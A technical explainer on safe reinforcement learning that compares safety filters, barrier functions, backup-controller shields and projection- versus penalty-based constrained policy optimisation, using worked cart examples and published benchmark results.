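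The policy can then be anything, even an untrained network. The hard part becomes building a filter that can identify which actions are safe in the current state.

### The closest safe action

The usual filter makes the smallest possible change to the action:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac12\|a - \pi_\theta(s)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a \text{ being safe in state } s.$$

If linear inequalities describe the safe actions, projecting an action onto the safe set is a quadratic program. It has as many unknowns as the action has components, so a computer can solve it at every control step.

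Suppose the engineer requires the cart's distance to the walkway, in metres, to be at least its speed in metres per second. The walkway starts half a metre beyond the mark, so the margin $m = (p + 0.5) - v$ must never be negative. Over a control step of 0.1 seconds the distance shrinks by $0.1v$ and the speed changes by $0.1a$. The new margin is $m - 0.1v - 0.1a$, and keeping it non-negative requires

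$$a \le 10m - v.$$

At $p = 0.55$ and $v = 1$ the margin is 0.05, so the highest safe acceleration is $-0.5$. With the overshooting gains $(1, 0.5)$, the policy proposes $0.55 - 0.5 = 0.05$, and the filter replaces this with $-0.5$. If the policy had proposed $-0.8$, the filter would not have changed it.

With no margin left, the rule becomes $a \le -v$. If the maximum braking is 2 metres per second squared, a safe action always exists at speeds up to 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, there may be no safe action for the filter to return.

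### Learning the constraint from logged data

The engineer derived that rule from a model of the cart. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the rule from data instead. They choose a measurable signal $c(s)$, such as the temperature in a data centre, that must stay below a limit $C$. A small neural network $g(s)$ predicts how strongly the signal responds to each component of the action:

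$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

If at most one constraint is active at a time, the closest safe action has a closed form:

$$a^* = \pi_\theta(s) - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top\pi_\theta(s) + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

This takes three lines of code, and Dalal and colleagues attach it to the policy network as a final "safety layer".

The model has no term for movement that continues when the action is zero. For the cart, let the signal be $-m$ and the limit 0. A network trained on random commands that average zero would correctly learn $g = 0.1$, but its prediction would leave out the $0.1v$ of margin that the cart loses whatever the action. At $p = 0.55$ and $v = 1$, this filter would allow accelerations of up to 0.5, including the unsafe 0.05. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by setting the limit a little inside the real boundary,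 so that corrections start early.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to stay inside a region and two with a spaceship that had to avoid walls. In ten training runs per task, the agent with the safety layer never broke a constraint in the evaluation episodes. Agents trained with a penalty for approaching the boundary broke constraints on every task, at all six penalty distances the researchers tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

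The count of zero excludes violations during data collection. To train $g$, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent broke a constraint. On real equipment, they would use a stricter limit at this stage and switch to a conservative controller when the system reached it. Unexpectedly, holding one random action for a whole episode gave a model with lower prediction error but a worse safety layer, so validation error is a poor predictor of how well the filter will protect the machine.

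### Dividing a cost limit among single actions

A one-step check doesn't fit a limit on expected total cost, since one action rarely uses up the whole allowance. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, divide the allowance among the steps. They start from a policy $\pi_B$ that meets the limit $h$ and let the new policy take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

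$$Q_C(s,a) - Q_C(s,\pi_B(s)) \le (1-\gamma)\big(h - J_C(\pi_B)\big),$$

where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking $a$ and then following $\pi_B$. The condition comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function is a quantity that must not increase along a trajectory.

With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and $\gamma = 0.99$, each action may add at most 0.1 to the expected future cost. The exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies then bounds the new policy's cost by $15 + 0.1/0.01 = 25$. Unlike the bound for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), it requires no trust region, because the condition holds in every state. However, it does require correct values of $Q_C$, which come from a neural network, even in states that the learner may never have seen.

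Chow and colleagues enforce the condition in two ways. Their parameter projection averages it over sampled states and corrects $\theta$, which is CPO without the line search. Their action projection keeps a separate condition for each state, linearises it in the action and applies a correction like Dalal's. (The printed formula adds the correction instead of subtracting it, which would push the action towards higher cost.) In simulated locomotion tasks, action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and exceeded the limit less.

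On a simulated navigation task, where the cost measured the energy of collisions, every method finished above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and randomness. They also used a policy trained with action projection to drive a real Fetch robot 500 metres through an office, where it avoided people walking. The robot wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

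### A barrier condition with a Gaussian process

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use a Gaussian process to make the filter more cautious where the dynamics are uncertain. They split the dynamics into a rough known model and an unknown remainder $d$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t).$$

The Gaussian process learns $d$ from the differences between the known model's predictions and the actual outcomes, and gives a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each state variable.

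The safe set consists of the states where a barrier function $m(s)$ is non-negative. The cart's margin is one example. The filter requires

$$m(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,m(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1,$$

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\eta$ per step and can't become negative. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the earlier rule for the cart, and a smaller $\eta$ makes it brake sooner. With $\eta = 0.1$ the rule becomes $a \le m - v$. At $p = 1$ and $v = 1$, where the margin is 0.5, the cart must now brake at 0.5, whereas the earlier rule would still have let it accelerate at 4.

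Cheng and colleagues use linear barrier functions, $m(s) = w^\top s + q$, and apply the condition at the pessimistic end of the model's confidence interval:

$$w^\top\big(f(s) + g(s)a + \mu_d(s)\big) + q - k\,|w|^\top\sigma_d(s) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,m(s) - \epsilon.$$

The multiplier $k$ sets the width of the interval. The slack $\epsilon$ gives the program a solution even when the brakes are too weak, and a very large penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever possible.

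For the cart at $p = 1$ and $v = 1$, suppose the unknown change in speed has mean zero and $k = 2$. The effect of the model's uncertainty on the filter is then as follows:

| Standard deviation of the unknown change in speed (m/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.005 | −0.6 |
| 0.02 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | −4.5 |

The filter therefore intervenes less as the cart collects data. In the last row, the brakes can't meet the condition, and braking at the maximum of 2 leaves a slack of 0.25. If the slack never exceeds some value $\epsilon$, the theorem still guarantees that the state stays in a larger set, $m(s) \ge -\epsilon/\eta$. For a slack of 0.25, that set is $m \ge -2.5$, which allows the cart to be up to 2.5 metres inside the walkway.

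If the slack is always zero, the state stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, provided the confidence intervals hold. This is true for any learning algorithm, but one that doesn't account for the filter would keep improving a policy that proposes collisions. Cheng and colleagues therefore make past corrections part of the next proposal. If the policy proposed 0.05 and the filter changed it to $-0.5$, the next round of learning starts from $-0.5$. A second network approximates the sum of all past corrections. Its errors can't make the cart unsafe, because the filter still checks the final action, but they invalidate the paper's separate guarantee on performance.

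In one simulation the learner had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too large. In another it controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least two metres from its neighbours. The filter always kept the pendulum and the car within their safe sets, while almost all the car trials without it ended in collisions. It prevented every collision even when one of the two learning algorithms never learned to drive the car well.

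The theorem assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state. In the pendulum test, the unknown part also depended on the action, because the wrong mass and length made the model underestimate the effect of the torque by a factor of about 2.7. The filter still worked, but its success there doesn't follow from the theorem. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a valid safe set is given, and they acknowledge that computing one is difficult. The cart's margin rule, for instance, is valid only up to 2 metres per second.

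The method in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (Fan and Li, 2019) needs no model of the dynamics or safe set. A Gaussian process predicts how a learned estimate of long-run safety cost changes from one step to the next, and the policy's objective penalises actions when a pessimistic prediction shows this estimate getting worse. On a simulated running robot, the method led to fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning and reached the latter's final return after about 50,000 steps instead of 700,000. However, the penalty only discourages dangerous actions and does not block them.

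### How a filter changes what the policy learns

When a policy learns behind a filter, the filter can change the policy's actions before the machine executes them. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that the result can be safe but worse than necessary, because the learner optimises a policy that the machine doesn't execute.

The problem is easiest to see in Q-learning, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A filter then moves that action to the closest safe one. If the action is a single number, the safe actions form an interval, and $Q$ has one peak, the result is the safe action with the highest estimate. When the action has two or more components, another safe action often has a higher estimate than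 the closest one.

Suppose the cart has two motors, and their commands $a_1$ and $a_2$ must not add up to more than 1. Let

$$Q = -(a_1 - 1)^2 - 9(a_2-1)^2.$$

$Q$ peaks at $(1,1)$. The projection moves this action to the closest safe point, $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $Q = -2.5$, but the best safe point is $(0.1, 0.9)$, where $Q = -0.9$. The projection cuts both commands equally, although cutting the second lowers $Q$ far more than cutting the first.

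The machine never executes actions outside the safe set, so the learner has no data there, and the peak of $Q$ it projects from may be an artefact of extrapolation. Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and maximising $Q$ directly over the safe actions. The learner must also restrict itself to safe actions when it computes its training targets.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but measure distance using the curvature of $Q$, which is similar to projecting parameters in the Fisher metric. In the two-motor example, where $Q$ is quadratic, the filter returns $(0.1, 0.9)$. When $Q$ is not quadratic, they bound how far the result can fall short of the best safe action. In a simulated quadrotor task, their filter maintained safety and lost less value than the ordinary projection.

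Policy gradients need a different correction. Let the policy be deterministic, so that it proposes $\pi_\theta(s)$ and the machine executes the projected action $a^*$. By the chain rule, the gradient must include the effect of the proposal on the executed action. When one linear constraint $g^\top a \le C$ is active,

$$a^* = \pi_\theta - \frac{g^\top\pi_\theta - C}{g^\top g}\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \pi_\theta} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}.$$

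This is the matrix $P$ from Rosen's method, applied to actions instead of parameters. The corrected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_a A(s,a^*)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the extra return from an action compared with following the filtered policy.

Pushing the proposal straight out through the boundary doesn't change the executed action at all, so that part of the gradient has to vanish. What remains lies along the boundary, in the directions $x$ with $g^\top x = 0$. These directions form the null space of the active constraint. For several constraints, possibly curved, Gros and colleagues collect an orthonormal basis of the null space in a matrix $N$ and derive

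$$M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1}N^\top,$$

where $H$ is the identity plus a term for the curvature of the boundary. With flat boundaries this reduces to $M = NN^\top$.

In the two-motor example, the gradient at the executed action $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $(1, 9)$, so following it would raise both commands. Multiplying it by $M$ gives $(-4, 4)$, which shifts effort from the first motor to the second and moves the action towards the best safe point. The gradient at that point is $(1.8, 1.8)$, which $M$ maps to zero, so learning stops.

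Leaving out $M$ does harm here mainly because real policies share parameters between states. If the policy could choose its action in each state independently, the filter would cancel the outward part of every update. Near the walkway, an uncorrected learner would keep changing the cart's gains to increase acceleration, because a little more acceleration earns more reward. The filter would block the extra acceleration there, but the new gains would also change how the cart drives everywhere else.

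The cart's action is a single number, so whenever the filter intervenes, $M$ is zero and the step contributes nothing to the gradient. A policy that always proposed dangerous actions would therefore learn nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) traces this loss of gradient to action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. The paper compares a design that differentiates through the filter, as above, with one that treats the filter as part of the environment. Aliasing harmed the first design more, and the paper proposes an added penalty to reduce the harm. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) passes the gradient of the reward through a model of the dynamics as well as the filter.

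For random policies, the remedy is simpler and doesn't need the matrix $M$. Many sampled actions can land on the same boundary point, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density, and its log-probability has no useful gradient. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner should use the log-probability of the action it sampled and the advantage of the action the machine executed. If the cart's policy samples 0.05 and the filter executes $-0.5$, the update makes 0.05 more or less likely depending on how well $-0.5$ turned out.

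### Handing over to a backup controller

A filter that looks one step ahead needs a safe set in which every state has a safe action. Another way to ensure that a safe action always exists is to keep a trusted fallback controller and check, before each action, that this controller could still take over afterwards.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, do this for systems with unknown dynamics. The engineer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, which is a region that the backup controller never leaves once inside. For the cart, the gains $(1, 2)$ could serve as the backup, with a small region around the mark as the invariant set. At each control step, the shield does the following:

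1. It takes the learned policy's proposed action and forecasts the next state with a Gaussian process, as PILCO does.
2. It continues the forecast for up to $N$ steps under the backup controller, using moment matching.
3. It draws a confidence ellipsoid around each forecast state, and checks that every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and that the last one lies in the invariant set.
4. If both checks succeed, the machine executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

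When a check fails, the backup can take over, because the previous check already established that it could do so from the current state. The learned policy can be any neural network, since the shield forecasts only one of its actions, whereas SafePen has to forecast a whole episode under the policy it is evaluating. The shielded policy trains on short simulated trajectories inside the Gaussian-process model, where unsafe actions do no harm.

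If each check may fail with probability $\epsilon_t$, the probability of an accident in an episode is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed safety is 90%. Demanding a much smaller $\epsilon_t$ costs no extra computation, whereas a shield that simulated random trajectories would need about 460,000 of them per action for $\epsilon_t = 0.00001$ at 99% confidence. (The paper gives 46,000, but its formula yields the larger number.)

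The theorem requires an accurately calibrated Gaussian process and forecasts that are close to Gaussian. It also needs larger ellipsoids than the paper uses, because the paper sets their size with the formula for a single variable. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with eleven state variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of the predicted states contains only about 76% of them. A state outside the ellipsoid isn't necessarily unsafe, so the true risk may still be small, but the proof doesn't establish the stated bound.

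The shield had no violations at the end of training on any of ten tasks, each with five runs. The table compares it with CPO and with DMPS, a shield that knows the exact dynamics and ran without noise. DMPS also had no violations.

| Task | Return with the shield | Return with DMPS | Return with CPO | Safe episodes with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
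| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Navigation around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 97.4% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the shield had or tied for the highest return among the methods without violations. The first row shows how much strict safety can restrict the learned policy. On Hopper, the backup controller acted at every step. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backup and the size of the invariant set.

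The results also cover only the end of training. Early on, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated, there were violations.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

An invariant set is hard to compute for a complicated machine, but a cautious policy is often available from a simulator or from old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build on such a policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, limits the expected total cost and keeps a running account during each episode. At step $t$, the learned policy may act only if

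$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i)}_{\text{cost so far}} + \;\gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t) \;<\; h,$$

where $\bar Q_C$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after this action. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and $\gamma^t = 0.5$. If $\bar Q_C$ is 24, the total is 22 and the learned policy acts. If it is 32, the total is 26 and the cautious policy acts instead.

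To compute $\bar Q_C$, the learner simulates the cautious policy in its dynamics model and adds a penalty at each step proportional to the model's uncertainty. As the learner collects data, the penalties shrink and the learned policy can act for longer.

SOOPER also accounts for the filter during training. The policy learns in a simulated version of the task that ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still collect, so avoiding the handover benefits it only if it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data that will let the filter allow more actions. Earlier methods often explored first and pursued the reward later, so they could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring.

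Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also bound the regret over $N$ episodes by a constant times $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the learner can still find out about the dynamics. This quantity grows with $N$, and if it grows faster than about $N^{1/7}$, the bound no longer implies that the average regret shrinks.

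The theorems assume Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and a calibrated model. They also assume that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal safe policy's. This last assumption is strong because the learner will take the machine to states the cautious policy would never have entered on its own.

The penalty for uncertainty is also very large in theory. With two state variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and costs of at most 1 per step, the formula multiplies the model's standard deviation by about 4,800. A standard deviation of only 0.001 at every step would add about 480 to the estimated total cost, so with a limit of 25 the learned policy would never act. The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how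 much their predictions differ, so the theorems don't directly cover the experiments.

Those experiments are nevertheless among the more demanding in this field. The researchers trained cautious policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics and continued learning under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and it matched or beat every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task where the policy received only camera images, and on PointGoal1 with a cautious policy learned from two million recorded transitions.

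Finally, they trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in steering and sensing. In five training runs, its return rose to roughly twice that of the cautious policy, and the measured total cost stayed within the limit throughout.

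## Whether projection keeps to limits better than penalties do

Safety filters need a known safe set, a backup controller or a cautious policy to fall back on. A learner with none of these has to keep its expected cost within the limit through its parameter updates. It can either project each update onto the estimated limit or subtract a penalty for cost from the reward.

Yang and colleagues, who developed PCPO, argue that a fixed penalty weight takes a lot of tuning and that a learned one adjusts too slowly to keep the policy within the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, agree that learned penalties adjust late, but they describe projection methods as computationally demanding and sensitive to approximation errors, since these methods rely on a linear estimate of the cost.

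### How a learned penalty sets its price

The usual penalty method is the Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method. It treats the penalty weight $\lambda$ as a price on cost and adjusts it after every batch of episodes:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1}(g - \lambda_k a), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_C(\theta_k) - h)\big).$$

As before, $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ is the Fisher matrix. Many versions leave out $H^{-1}$ and use ordinary gradients. The penalty weight rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a rate set by $\beta$.

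Projection methods also use a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO and PCPO recompute it at every update, whereas Lagrangian methods carry it over from one update to the next.

The two-parameter example used earlier to compare CPO and PCPO, with $g = (1,2)$, $a = (1,1)$, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, shows why this matters. If the policy starts exactly at the limit, a multiplier of 1.2 keeps the cost there. CPO and PCPO with KL projection find this value immediately. A Lagrangian learner that starts with $\lambda = 0$ and uses $\beta = 0.5$ takes seven updates to pass it, and by then the cost is 0.73 over the limit. The cost is back under the limit after 13 updates, but the multiplier has risen to almost 3, so the learner keeps reducing cost and losing reward until the cost is 1.08 below the limit. In this linear example the oscillations never die out, though in real problems the curvature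 of the reward can damp them.

Noise in the cost estimate affects the penalty method less because it responds more slowly. If the estimate from one batch is 0.1 below the true cost, projection lets the true cost rise by 0.1 in a single update. The same error changes $\lambda$ by only 0.05, which raises the cost at the next update by about 0.006.

The multiplier also handles consistent errors better. If the linear estimate understates the cost increase by 0.1 at every update, projection can settle at 0.1 over the limit. The multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost matches the limit on average.

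Since $\lambda$ adds up past excesses, it works like the integral term of a PID controller. PID Lagrangian methods add the other two terms, so $\lambda$ also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. This reduces the swings but leaves the user more settings to choose.

### Switching between reward and cost

In 2021, Xu, Liang and Lan published CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization), which has no multiplier. It improves the reward when the estimated costs are within their limits (plus a small tolerance) and otherwise reduces a violated cost. Khattar and colleagues later used the same rule within each task. Xu, Liang and Lan prove that after $T$ updates, the returned policy's shortfall in reward and excess cost are both at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, apart from estimation and approximation errors. Halving the $1/\sqrt T$ term takes four times as many updates.

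Switching between reward steps and cost steps wastes updates when the steps undo each other. In the two-parameter example, a reward step raises the reward by 0.2 and the cost by 0.15, while a cost step lowers the cost by 0.125 and the reward by 0.15. A learner that switches between them to stay near the limit gains about 0.009 in reward per update, compared with 0.02 for KL projection.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this waste. When the reward and safety gradients conflict, their method corrects both with the two formulas that Hao and colleagues later used in their cone method. A small enough step along the corrected update harms neither objective. This is a better argument for the correction than the one Gu and colleagues give, which is that the corrected update is at least as long as the plain average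 of the two gradients. That isn't always true. For gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, both corrected gradients are zero, while the plain average is $(-0.5, 0)$.

### What PCPO's own tests compared

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four kinds of task, with five runs each:

- In the gather task, an agent collected green apples but could take only a limited number of red fruit.
- In the circle task, the reward was for moving along a wide circle, but the agent had to stay inside a narrower region.
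- In the grid task, the agent controlled traffic lights, which could stay red for at most seven seconds at a time.
- In the bottleneck task, it steered autonomous cars through a merge without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds.

The first two tasks used both a simple point mass and a four-legged "ant" robot.

For the same reward improvement, PCPO accumulated 66 times less constraint violation than CPO on the point-circle task and 15 times less on point-gather. Across all tasks, the paper reports an average of 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods.

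Like PCPO, CPO recomputes the weight on its constraint at each update, so it isn't a learned-penalty method. PCPO's faster recovery from violations may explain much of the gap between them. The factors of 66 and 15 are therefore weak evidence about whether projection is better than a learned penalty.

The paper shows penalty learners only on the two point-mass tasks. On point-circle, the cost of the learner with an adaptive multiplier fluctuated, and Yang and colleagues found it too conservative about reward. A fixed penalty came close to the limit with slightly more reward, but only after considerable tuning. (The printed objective for both learners adds the cost term instead of subtracting it, which would reward violations and is presumably a misprint.)

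PCPO kept to the constraints better with ordinary distance than with KL projection, although the safety theorem covers only the KL version. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in the Fisher matrix, which the KL projection relies on, caused this.

### Independent benchmarks

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks whose layout changes every episode. To their surprise, CPO performed poorly by comparison. Achiam was also the lead author of *Constrained Policy Optimization*, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. They don't defend fixed penalties either, because nobody can work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before training.

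*On-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page for the open-source library OmniSafe, gives results for many more methods. It covers 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps. In six velocity tasks, a robot has to move forward without going too fast, and in eight navigation tasks it has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

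The table counts the tasks on which each method's mean cost was at most 25. TRPO and PPO are standard policy-gradient algorithms that limit the size of each update. "Lag" marks versions with a Lagrange multiplier. CUP combines projection with a multiplier, and P3O uses a fixed penalty.

| Method | Velocity tasks within the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 8) | Average cost on navigation tasks |
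|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 79 |
| TRPO-Lag | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| PPO-Lag | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 50 |

Projection did very well on the velocity tasks and badly on the navigation tasks, probably because the cost estimates were worse in navigation. A robot's speed changes smoothly with its policy and gives a cost signal at almost any moment. Collisions with hazards are rarer and depend on the random layout, so the estimated cost and its gradient are noisier.

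The multipliers' lead on navigation is less impressive when returns are considered. The PID version met the limit on CarButton1 with a return of $-0.3$ and on PointGoal2 with 1.7. Unconstrained TRPO scored 22 and 26 on these tasks, so the constrained policies hardly performed the tasks. If a method has to meet the limit and also reach half the return of unconstrained TRPO, then PCPO, TRPO-Lag and the PID version each succeed on one navigation task, PointGoal1, and CPO and PPO-Lag succeed on none. On PointGoal1, PCPO and TRPO-Lag had nearly the same return, 18.6 and 18.5, and the same mean cost of 23.0.

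PCPO's return was also lower than CPO's on all six velocity tasks, for example 1,678 against 2,786 on HalfCheetah. This fits the earlier calculation that PCPO takes shorter steps than CPO for the same trust-region setting.

A count of mean costs doesn't show how much the results vary. PPO-Lag met the limit on CarGoal1 with a mean of 21.7, but the standard deviation was 32. CPO exceeded it on PointGoal1 with a mean of 28.8 and a standard deviation of 7.8. An engineer could correct a consistent excess like CPO's by setting a stricter limit, but this wouldn't make PPO-Lag's results less variable.

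### Penalties that react sooner

Recent penalty methods try to remove the delay without adopting a full projection. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, make the price depend on how much room is left below the limit. With slack $x = h - J_C$ and a setting $\tau$, the price is

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 1/(\tau x) & \text{if } x \ge 1/\tau^2,\\ \tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

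With $\tau = 10$, the penalty weight is 0.1 when the slack is 1 and 1 when the slack is 0.1. It reaches 10 at a slack of 0.01 and stays there, even beyond the limit. The penalty therefore starts to restrain the learner before it violates the limit. A bonus for informative actions near the boundary encourages exploration there.

The paper motivates this with the claim that an ordinary multiplier imposes no penalty inside the limit, which is true only if $\lambda$ is zero. In the earlier example, $\lambda$ was still almost 3 when the learner was already back under the limit.

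The preemptive penalty kept its mean cost within the limit on all four velocity tasks, with six runs on each, while TRPO-Lag did so on only one. The difference in stability was larger. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, the preemptive penalty had a cost of $432 \pm 16$ and a return of 3,747, while TRPO-Lag had a cost of $515 \pm 294$ and a return of 3,303. The limits were half the cost of an unconstrained learner, at least ten times looser than OmniSafe's limit of 25. The researchers didn't compare the preemptive penalty with the projection algorithm, although both are abbreviated PCPO.

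They also state that it accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, by a gap that grows without bound as training continues. This can't hold in general, because neither approach has any violations if the limit is so loose that no policy can exceed it.

Belouadah and colleagues keep the multiplier and add a correction based on the distance to the feasible set. If the policy is over its limit by $b$, the shortest step to the linearised boundary has length $b/\|a\|$. They warn that aiming exactly at the boundary in one update can be too aggressive when the gradients are noisy. Their algorithm, CSPO, therefore aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess:

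$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{b}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

With $b = 0.2$, $a = (1,1)$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the step is $(-0.03, -0.03)$ and leaves an excess of 0.14. Seven such steps would remove more than 90% of the original violation. With $\alpha = 1$, the step projects the current policy onto the limit in Euclidean distance.

CSPO adds a quadratic penalty whose gradient matches this step, then trains as usual instead of taking the step directly. While the policy is over the limit, the effective penalty weight is $\lambda + \alpha b/\|a\|^2$. With a small learning rate, one gradient step removes much less than the fraction $\alpha$ of the violation. The extra penalty is zero within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem. The proof guarantees progress only for violations above a threshold, which is higher for smaller $\alpha$.

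Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, running each method five times. The table gives the return on four of these tasks, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit was again 25.

| Task | PCPO | CPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,729 (18.5) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 4,706 (14.7) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
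| Hopper | 1,113 (22.5) | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 19.8 (27.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, and PPO-Lag met it on five. CSPO didn't always have the highest return, though. On HalfCheetah it scored 2,008, while FOCOPS, another method that combines projection with a multiplier, scored 2,871 and also met the limit.

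In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, which used the OmniSafe library, PCPO missed the limit on PointGoal and PPO-Lag met it. In OmniSafe's own results for PointGoal1, PCPO met the limit and PPO-Lag missed it by 0.8. Since both used the same library, small differences between methods evidently don't carry over well from one set of runs to another.

CSPO's success supports both sides of the dispute. It corrects violations using the same geometry as a projection, but it applies only part of the correction and uses a multiplier for the long-run adjustment. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.85$ for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, which fits the idea that a learner should rely less on its cost estimates in navigation tasks. They give a different reason for the choice, which is that violations in locomotion tend to be sudden and large.

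### Violations during training

Much of the disagreement arises because the results measure different things. The factors of 66 and 15 for PCPO are based on violations accumulated during training, while OmniSafe's table gives the cost after ten million steps. A method can violate its limit heavily for most of training and still finish with a safe policy.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the return and cost of the final policy. Later benchmarks don't always do this. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, for example, compares five policy-gradient algorithms on constrained tasks but doesn't cover safe exploration during training.

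Belouadah and colleagues measure how many training epochs (batches of 20,000 steps) a learner needs to get back under the limit after exceeding it. On PointGoal, CSPO needed 3.1 epochs on average and PPO-Lag 7.1, and CSPO had 66 violations to PPO-Lag's 112. Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs and PPO-Lag in 14.0, but both had about 122 violations. On PointButton, CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lag, 104 against 83.

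The table of these results doesn't include CPO or PCPO, so it can't show whether projection is safer during training. The violation rate also excludes the first 30% of training, when an untrained policy may be most dangerous.

Even a well-tuned learner will often exceed its limit. When more cost brings more reward, the learner ends up close to the limit, and small random changes put some policies above it. If these changes were symmetric around the limit, half of the policies would violate it. An engineer who wants most training policies to comply has to aim below the real limit, whichever method she uses.

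### A comparison that would settle the question

Most published comparisons change several things at once. PPO-Lag and PCPO, for instance, differ in both their reward step and how they handle cost. Running them on a shared platform, as *GUARD* (2023) proposes for safe reinforcement learning in general, makes the conditions more consistent but doesn't remove these differences.

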